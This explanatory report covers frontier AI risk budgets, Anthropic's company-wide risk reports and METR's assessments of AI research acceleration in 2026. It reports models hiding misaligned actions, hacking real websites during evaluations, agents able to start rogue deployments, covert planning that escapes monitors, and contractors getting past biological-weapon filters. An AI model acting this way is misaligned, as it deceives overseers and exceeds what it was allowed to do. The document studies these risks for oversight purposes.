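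Calculating the four points requires comparing the present with a world that has neither model. However, developers use different baselines. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), this inconsistency, together with baselines that shift over time, could allow absolute risk to rise undetected across the industry.

Koessler and colleagues also ask whether a company should count the models it expects from competitors as part of the background risk. If it does, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Including them still makes sense when the company is deciding on one release, because it controls only the difference its own model makes. An assessor calculating an industry total should count every model and not subtract any as background.

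### Risk budgets

A risk budget is a limit on the total, which someone then divides among the sources. In *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous monitoring of AI risk, the total is simply the sum of the limits for data, hardware and models:

B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models)

The estimated risk R must not exceed B. Adding up probabilities like this is cautious in one respect, because the chance of at least one event can't exceed the sum. But each component's share has to account for how it combines with the others. If an assessor estimates each component's risk with the others held at last year's level, the sum will miss interactions like the one between hacking and planning.

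*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should in principle set the limit on total risk through a democratically legitimate process, because the limit is the risk that society as a whole agrees to accept. It adds that developers now set the limit implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and few outsiders can tell what it is. Until regulators act, developers should state their limits openly and consult the public. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. A company has a conflict of interest, since it earns the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the risk. A national regulator, however, can't control foreign developers whose models people use in its country.

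There are several ways to divide a total:

- By harm, with one share for biological weapons, another for cyberattacks, and so on. This matches the way developers already organise their tests.
- By developer. Equal shares are simple, but everyone's share shrinks when a new company enters, and a company with few users gets as much as one with hundreds of millions.
- By model, which is easy to check at release but leaves the total open unless there is also a limit on the number of models.

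Setting a risk limit for each model also rewards developers for splitting capabilities across models. Under a 1% limit, a developer can't release a model that carries a 1.8% risk. But if it can sell the same capabilities as two specialised models that carry a 0.9% risk each, both pass, and the total risk is still about 1.8%. The developer might have ordinary commercial reasons for offering two products, so the split alone isn't evidence of bad faith.

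Koessler and colleagues give the principle that would prevent this: a limit should be stricter when it covers less. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which barely changed the permitted total. But under the single limit, a launch can exceed 30 in a million from debris if the other two risks are low enough. An AI developer with a single limit on total risk could similarly accept more biological risk after improving its cyber safeguards, so regulators might want a limit for each harm as well as the total.

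The finance paper also recommends limits at two levels, one for a single agent's episode of work and one for the whole fleet of agents. In its coordination scenario, every agent stays well within its own limit while the fleet reaches the aggregate limit. The firm could not prevent this by enforcing the individual limits more strictly.

Other industries often limit a rate and let the total grow with use. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At 10 million flight-hours a year, that allows one such failure per century on average, and at 100 million, one per decade. Letting the total grow may be acceptable for aircraft, where one failure affects one flight and more flying brings more benefit, but it is harder to defend for a catastrophe that could affect millions of people who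 never used the product.

A yearly risk budget for AI would match the business calendar, but Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the harm might come long after the period the model's assessment covered. One solution is to count all of a model's expected risk, including later harm, in the year of its release.

A budget could also encourage developers to use up whatever risk they are allowed. Many industries guard against this with two limits. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, and between the two, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer well under the higher limit therefore still has a reason to improve its safeguards.

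### The objection from false precision

Adding up speculative probabilities produces a total that looks much more exact than it is. In the ten-model example, the estimate for each model ran from 0.06% to 4.5%. If analysts use the same method and the same experts for all ten, they will probably make similar errors for each, and the errors won't cancel out. The total could then be anywhere from about 0.6% to 37%, even if the risks are independent. Publishing the total as 4.9% without that range would mislead people.

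A firm limit also gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can use the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the result it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest using outside assessors, or separate assessors for each stage of an attack, to make the final estimate harder to manipulate. For now, they advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

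The main reply is that capability thresholds can themselves contain a tolerance for risk without stating it, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats each threshold in one developer's framework as an implicit risk tolerance. It accepts that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, but argues that the developer should state its tolerance because it will operate with one either way.

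A developer that checks every model against the same threshold, without limiting the number of models, in effect treats ten models just below the threshold as no worse than one. That is right only if the models' risks overlap almost completely, or if each risk is so small that ten together hardly matter. Either could be true, but the developer should say which it believes and why.

This reply shows that developers already make assumptions about the total, but not that anyone can estimate it well. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* compares its rough scores to the risk weights in international bank rules, which are also estimates but have still been useful for calibration. The comparison is limited because banks can check their estimates against large numbers of loan defaults, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

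Comparisons between totals are more reliable than the totals themselves. If the ten risks are independent, releasing ten models instead of one multiplies the risk by about ten at the bottom of the range and by about eight at the top. So a regulator who doesn't know whether the total is 1% or 30% can still learn that it has grown severalfold. To make this comparison, the regulator mainly needs to know how far the risks overlap or depend on each other. Developers can describe much of that without giving any probabilities, because they know which of their models are in service, which share a filter or a base model, and which are open to the same customers.

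## Company-wide risk reports issued on a schedule

A developer can use a company-wide risk report to describe which models it has in service and what those models have in common. Anthropic has published such reports since February 2026.

### Why Anthropic added scheduled reports

When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

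Long studies are hard to fit into a report tied to a launch. If a study takes five months and the developer replaces its best model every two months, the results will always be about an older model. In a periodic report, staff can use the findings whenever the study finishes, as long as they explain why the findings apply to the models now in service.

Anthropic had already tried something similar in May 2025, when it wrote a report on its safeguards. It found the report useful for understanding the risks itself and for explaining them to the public.

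### How the reports work

As Anthropic describes them in the February report and in its policy, the company-wide reports work roughly like this:

1. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The first came out on 24 February 2026 and the second on 14 August, 171 days later.
2. Staff consider all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, up to the coverage date.
3. They assess four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models in sensitive roles, and automated research. For each threat, they describe how harm could come about, what the models can do and which safeguards are in place, and then rate the remaining risk.
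4. They discuss both the company's marginal risk and the "absolute" risk across the industry.
5. They judge whether the benefits of the company's work justify the risks. If the company goes ahead partly because the marginal risk is small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.
6. Anthropic publishes the report online, with some passages removed for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy.

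Compared with a system card, a risk report mainly adds an assessment of safeguards. A system card mostly covers what a model can do, but to rate the remaining risk, staff also have to consider how well the filters, monitoring and security work in practice.

The policy requires outside review only for "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic intends to match its threshold for automated research. Roughly, a model meets that threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Under that definition, a model could become much more dangerous in biology without counting as highly capable. In February, Anthropic said its current models didn't yet require outside review.

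Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review itself, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's policy change log (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers see the full report or a minimally redacted version. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out. Outsiders can also review a report when no review is required, as METR (2026) did with the February report's section on automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterwards.

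### Misalignment: from "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". It based this rating mainly on Opus 4.6, then its most capable model and the one its staff used most. The company did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the tests.

Anthropic considered severe harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did. It considered severe harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did such work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, though this would depend on the models' goals and on how well staff monitored them. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to The Next Web. The company had clearly moved towards the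 more dangerous case, although this doesn't show how much oversight there was.

In a separate assessment in April, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than before. It had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, hide what they were doing. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August report.

For that report, Anthropic set out a more formal argument, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through claim by claim. It divides the risk into three parts and adds them up:

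R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

In each part, p is the chance that a kind of misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The three kinds are:

- misalignment that Anthropic already knows about
- unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in a broad range of situations
- unknown misalignment that appears only in particular conditions, which testers may have missed

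Anthropic argues that the known kind causes little expected harm, and that the broad unknown kind is very unlikely because tests or everyday use would probably have revealed it. It is less confident about the kind that appears only in particular conditions. The argument depends heavily on the claim that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as making complicated plans without leaving signs in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is wrong, many of its other claims fail too.

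A single error could therefore lead staff to underestimate several terms at once. Suppose they put p at 1% and u at 10% for the broad unknown kind, so the expected unprevented harm is 0.1% of h. If the model is much better at hiding than they think, p might be 5%, and u might be 80% because safeguards are less likely to stop something nobody has noticed. The expected unprevented harm would then be 4% of h, or 40 times the original estimate.

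thezvi accepts the formula as a matter of accounting but doesn't know how anyone would measure the terms. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related objection. Such assessments rely on the claim that alignment tests would reveal dangerous tendencies, and it argues that the available evidence doesn't strongly support this. Anthropic was itself only "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

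Anthropic raised the rating because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior people at the company argued on both sides.

thezvi thinks "low" was the minimum Anthropic could consistently have chosen. The formula covers only misalignment that arises by accident. Anthropic leaves out misalignment that somebody plants deliberately, on the grounds that this risk is low. But if one part of the total is "low", the total can't be "very low". thezvi is right about this if the labels mean the same thing in both places. He would be inclined to rate the overall risk "medium", though he points out that none of these labels has a strict definition.

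The move from "very low" to "low" is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's falling confidence than of a particular increase in danger. It still matters for readers of system cards, because the Opus 5 card, less than a month earlier, had described the risk as very low but higher than before Mythos Preview.

The report also describes internal monitoring that isn't specific to any one model. Automated monitors check some of the work models do for staff, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. A second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice everything important. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when it reviewed old tests after the events at OpenAI.

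Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft for 24 minutes, with access to internal documents, code and Slack channels. The review said the misalignment section was largely faithful, but that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without fully addressing them.

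This is useful because outsiders now know that the redacted incident exists. But it can't replace independent review, since Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose what it could see and decided what to do about its criticisms.

### Eleven months without biological filters

The most serious correction in the August report concerns known chemical and biological weapons. It results from the lapse in Anthropic's filters between May 2025 and April 2026, which affected all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models.

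According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and produced the 133 million unfiltered exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers the filters were meant to block. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

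The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Staff had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

They had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the human users had written during the period and flag harmful biological content:

| Result of the search | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
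| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen ones from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

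That conclusion is plausible, but the search was weakest among red-teamers, where an attacker was most likely to be. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so an attacker in that job would have been hard to spot. Staff also read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If none of those 30 was concerning, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. With so few transcripts, it would be worth reading them all and checking who wrote them.

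The result also depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation. Staff can estimate this by hiding known examples among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the model flags. A search that turns up nothing is fairly reassuring if the model flags 90 of 100 known examples, but much less so if it flags 50.

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to models, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the blocking filters. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to The Next Web, nobody took the model itself or reached customer data.

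In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", but it now considers the risk at that time to have been "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) counts this as one of two ratings that got worse, neither of which rose above "low".

A report on a single model probably wouldn't have revealed the lapse. Developers usually write system cards at launch, when they can test how well a filter works but not whether it will run on all traffic for the next year. The lapse also continued through several releases, so if Anthropic had added a note to each affected card, readers would have had to combine the notes to see that one setting had caused an eleven-month problem.

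The filters were still off when Anthropic published its company-wide report in February, and staff had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk. They had set out to cover every model, but they also needed to cover every route people could use to reach one. Staff could check each route by sending a harmless test message that the filter should block and confirming that it does.

The schedule also delayed disclosure. The lapse ended in April, and the public learned about it at least three and a half months later. Anthropic could have disclosed it sooner in an incident notice. The scheduled report was still valuable because Anthropic had put an overall rating on record in February and had to explain in August why that rating was wrong. Anthropic also warned that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

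### METR's assessment of four companies

Anthropic wrote both reports about itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is an outside assessment of four participating companies over the same period: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed each company rather than a particular model, and designed the exercise so that METR could repeat it periodically without waiting for model releases.

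Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The companies also provided non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, which decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

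METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

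The companies could not veto the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information. But the companies still had considerable influence:

- Until it approved the release of its non-public information, any company could withdraw without METR telling the public. If five companies had started and one had left, readers would have seen the same four names.
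- Companies could redact or anonymise their information. METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

METR openly gave its reason, which is that it needs good working relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions and said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to them. The main finding is also uncomfortable enough that the companies evidently didn't use the report as advertising. But because METR avoided comparisons, readers can't use the report to find out which company has the biggest problem.

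For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, METR's exercise is probably the closest equivalent to Anthropic's company-wide reports. The two companies publish their own system cards, addenda and safety reports after launches, updates or new test results, not on a schedule. When Anthropic's August report came out, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. But METR's exercise was a pilot, with a repeat only tentatively planned for late 2026, and it covered misalignment inside the companies, not customers' misuse of models.

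### What still falls between reports

Scheduled reports work well for models that never launch, such as Anthropic's internal Model 2. The February report also includes brief alignment assessments of a version of Opus 4.6 with fewer refusals and of a Claude model for government use.

New public models can still be missing from the report for a while. The August report's coverage date was 15 July, 30 days before publication, so its overall assessment left out Opus 5, which Anthropic released between those dates. The omission mattered more because Anthropic had skipped biology tests with human participants for Opus 5.

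How long a model has to wait depends on the interval between reports (T) and the delay from coverage date to publication (D). A model released just before the coverage date waits for D, and one released just after it waits for almost T + D. If releases are spread evenly, the average wait is

T/2 + D

If reports come out every six months with a one-month delay, the wait is between one and seven months, and four on average. That average is longer than the Opus line took to catch up with Anthropic's best model at hacking. If reports come out every three months with the same delay, the average wait is two and a half months.

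Anthropic's separate analyses of "significantly more capable" models help, but they may leave out a model that is only slightly better, or equally good and cheaper. Just before publication, Anthropic could add a page listing every model released since the coverage date and explaining whether the ratings still apply. This would take much less work than moving the coverage date for the whole report.

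Scheduled reports can also show how small changes have added up, if readers compare the text as well as the verdicts. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. It then changed its threshold for this risk from models that can "significantly help" to those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help the relevant attackers but didn't meet the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic concluded both times that its models fell short, but its view of what they could do had changed a great deal.

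This comparison works because Anthropic described the models' abilities in words that don't depend on the threshold. It doesn't show how much the models improved, though. Measuring that requires anchor tests, which a company-wide report doesn't automatically include. In February, Anthropic drew much of its capability evidence from system cards, so any gaps or changes in the tests carried over into the company-wide report.

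Staff can cover every model without studying how people might combine them. In February, Anthropic focused on Opus 4.6 for all four threats. For known chemical and biological weapons, it added Sonnet 4, the most capable model with only the company's lighter safeguards. Adding Sonnet 4 was sensible because an attacker may choose a weaker model that answers over a stronger one that refuses. To find out what an attacker could do with both models, staff would have to test a person or agent with access to both.

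Hacking is the largest omission among the threats. The August report has no separate section on it, even though Anthropic gave incidents in hacking tests as its reason for raising its misalignment rating. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but he thinks such a report has to cover them in practice. Readers have to follow the rise in hacking ability through the system cards instead.

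Important findings can also be hard to find in long reports. The February report was just over 100 pages and the August report was 186. thezvi, who was sceptical of these reports at first, found almost all of the August material new and was glad that Anthropic had disclosed it. But The Next Web observed that most press coverage led with the misalignment rating. The disclosure about missing biological filters was in the fourth section. Anthropic could open each report with a short list of rating changes, incidents and corrections since the last one.

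## A case: AI research automation in Anthropic's reports, February to November 2026

In 2026, both of Anthropic's company-wide risk reports and several of its system cards discussed the risk that AI models would automate or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. METR reviewed Anthropic's claims in May and November, so readers can compare what the company published at each point with what outsiders later found.

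Anthropic's February risk report describes two ways that using AI to speed up AI research could go wrong. If people control the research, it could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If AI systems with dangerous goals do the research, they could cause a catastrophe. Faster AI research could also make other AI dangers arrive sooner.

Anthropic's threshold for this risk is an early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) that by the time a model crosses it, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Its policy also requires outside review at roughly that point. If Anthropic is slow to notice that a model has crossed the threshold, all of these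 measures could come late.

### February's "very low"

Anthropic's February report gave automated research the lowest of its four ratings, and the only one without qualification. The report had five pages on the subject and 45 on sabotage. Opus 4.6 could do long software tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic thought it was "far from being able to fully automate" the work needed for research in key fields. The evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. Anthropic already expected its tests to saturate and hoped to develop new ones.

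The report calls Opus 4.6 the company's most capable model, but that was either already out of date or became so within days. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a later message in which chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February. He didn't give the day, so the models may have arrived after the report's coverage date.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the rating but not the argument for it. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

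The miscount probably mattered less than the sample size. In a hypothetical survey where none of 20 respondents thinks the model could replace a researcher, up to 14% of all staff could still think so, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 left the question blank, the limit would rise only to 15%. But a reader who finds a mistake like this has reason to wonder how carefully the company checked everything else.

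METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. This turned out to be the most important criticism, because by autumn the debate was about acceleration.

METR would probably have disagreed with "very low" if it had had only the published evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence when many people have used a model for months, but it doesn't help in assessing a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

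METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and described the differences in an appendix. Readers can therefore see what METR thought of the evidence before Anthropic's corrections.

### Spring and summer: weaker than the best model

Mythos Preview, from April, was a large step towards automated research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's system card, reports that it completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. The analysis also converts the model's benchmark gain into METR's time horizon, and estimates that the horizon rose from about 12 hours to 87 in two months. The 87-hour figure is an extrapolation far beyond the range in which METR considers its estimates reliable.

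The next few system cards were less informative about this risk. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. It made a similar comparison for Sonnet 5 in June, and in July it wrote that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5.

These comparisons may all be correct, but they don't show whether research is speeding up. Staff can use the company's strongest model for their own work, whether or not the company has released it. If that model doubles the pace of research, the pace stays doubled when the company releases a weaker one.

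With Fable 5, Anthropic also introduced safeguards for "frontier LLM development", including one that switches to an Opus model. This suggests the company already considered help with building advanced language models sensitive enough to restrict.

In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate the acceleration from outside Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

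A simple model shows how eight times the code could mean roughly twice the research:

Y = Cˢ × E¹⁻ˢ

Y is a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, E is everything else that goes into the work, and s is the weight of code, between 0 and 1. If C rises eightfold and E stays the same, output grows by a factor of 2.8 when s is 1/2, 2 when s is 1/3, and 1.7 when s is 1/4.

Even if every researcher gets twice as much done, AI progress may not double, because experiments also need computing power. If researchers' output and computing power have equal weight in a formula of the same kind, doubling researchers' output alone speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.4. So Kwa could be right about researchers even if Anthropic's overall progress hadn't doubled.

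### How the threshold changed

In 2025, Anthropic planned to strengthen its security if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or accelerate scaling too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. In its February 2026 risk report, the company discussed whether a model could fully automate research in key fields, which is much more than automating one entry-level job.

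The policy that took effect in July 2026 puts a number on acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

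The same policy also counts a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

None of these wordings is stricter than the others in every case. A company could replace all its junior researchers with AI and still see little acceleration if limited computing power slowed its research. It would meet the 2025 threshold for replacing a junior researcher but not the doubling threshold. AI assistants that help every researcher could also double the pace without fully automating any job. Readers therefore can't compare verdicts reached under different wordings, as with the rewording of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

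The doubling threshold is also hard to apply in time. If the pace doubles in January and staff need six months of new models to distinguish this from noise, they can't confirm it until July. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old pace. The threshold includes what the company "expects", which should help, but only if staff are willing to act on a forecast.

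### August's "low"

Anthropic's rating of the risk rose from "very low" in February's table to "low" in its August report. ai.rud.is writes that the rating "stays at" low, though with noticeably less conviction, because the best task-based tests had saturated. The confusion may come from the February summary, in which Anthropic also called all four risks "low" as a group.

Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its internal research, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of that work, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

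CoBench, one of the tests in the report, still left room for higher scores. thezvi gives these results:

| Model | Status | CoBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Limited release in April | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Released in June | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | Internal only | 62.8% |

The score declines slightly between the two released models. If Model 2 is included, the best score is eight points higher than in April.

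Three scores are still weak evidence of a trend. If the test had 100 tasks, even the 12.5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2 wouldn't be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. A higher score on a research test also doesn't show how much faster a whole company of researchers works.

### From 1.5 to "may imminently meet"

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its models do. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a brief instruction, with human oversight. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

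The index adds to the evidence of a trend, but the threshold is about pace, which can't be calculated from the share of work the models lead. If the models mostly lead quick and easy tasks, the rest may still take people nearly as long as all of the work did before.

Later that month, in its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration but estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The estimate supports the finding only weakly, because "at least 1.5" doesn't rule out two. The card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave a figure of about 1.7.

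In early November, Anthropic filed the document that US companies need before selling shares to the public. In the passage Cotra quotes, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. This was its clearest warning so far, and it nearly meets the part of the threshold that depends on what Anthropic "expects", although "may" is weaker than "expects".

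### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published two documents on 5 November. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

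METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. If researchers plot each model's index against time, the slope of the line is the rate of progress. The acceleration is the ratio of two slopes:

A = (slope since October 2025) / (slope before October 2025)

METR estimated A at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index used to rise by ten points a year, it would now rise by about 19. From all its evidence, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

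This is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 partly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October.

METR had considered a large acceleration surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on computing power. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October came from AI's help with research, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times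 during the work and wasn't confident in this finding.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide progress.

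The index focuses on tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and some growth rates had risen further just before the study ended.

The choice of October 2025 as the dividing date could also affect the result. Analysts who pick a date because the trend bends there are likely to find a bigger change than if they had chosen the date in advance. They can check this by moving the date a few months either way.

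METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its broad conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. For instance, a reader who doubts the 80% figure can't follow most of the reasoning behind it.

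### Had the July models crossed the threshold?

The second November document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviews the August risk report. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. METR had seen a private version of the report and much of the company's other data.

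Anthropic and METR may agree about the facts. If the chance that the models had crossed the threshold was 35%, Anthropic could honestly write that it didn't believe they had, while METR called it plausible. The disagreement would then be about the standard of proof. Since the threshold is meant as an early warning, the more cautious standard makes more sense. Anthropic also uses that standard for known biological weapons, where it applies safeguards to models that only might meet the threshold.

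A correction of little more than 5% would raise METR's October figure of 1.9 to the twofold mark. If AI had already sped up research by 10% during METR's baseline period, the acceleration over a true pre-AI rate would be 2.1. If the fastest sustained rate before AI was 10% higher than METR's baseline, the acceleration over that rate would be 1.7. Neither figure establishes what was true in July, because METR's estimate includes models that finished training after that.

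The result also depends on what "twice as fast" is compared with. The July policy compares today's pace with the past. Benzinga's account of the August report compares it with how fast research would now go without AI. With METR's figures, these comparisons give different answers:

| | Pace |
|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | 1.0 |
| October 2026 | 1.9 |
| October 2026 without AI's contribution (80% of the extra 0.9) | 1.18 |
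| Speed-up over the past | 1.9 times |
| Speed-up over research without AI | 1.6 times |

Anthropic could therefore be almost exactly at the threshold in its policy while correctly reporting that AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

Cotra concludes from METR's study and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR, but she wasn't part of the project and didn't see the unredacted report. Her conclusion is reasonable given a central estimate near two, but the interval also includes a pace well below two.

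### Did the crossing fall between reports?

The verdicts and the evidence behind them look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Models | Threshold or comparison | Evidence | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic, risk report | Opus 4.6 | Full automation of research in key fields | Staff survey, software tasks | "Very low", no qualification |
| April | Anthropic, system card | Mythos Preview | Policy threshold at the time | Two of three tasks over 40 hours | Not crossed |
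| May | METR, review | Opus 4.6 | Automation of research in any key field | METR's tests, non-public material | Agrees with "very low", evidence inadequate |
| 28 May | Anthropic, system card | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Capability comparison | Frontier not advanced |
| June | Anthropic, system card | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Policy threshold at the time | CoBench score for Mythos 5 published later | Not crossed |
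| 30 June | Anthropic, system card | Sonnet 5 | Stronger Opus and Mythos models | Capability comparison | Frontier not advanced |
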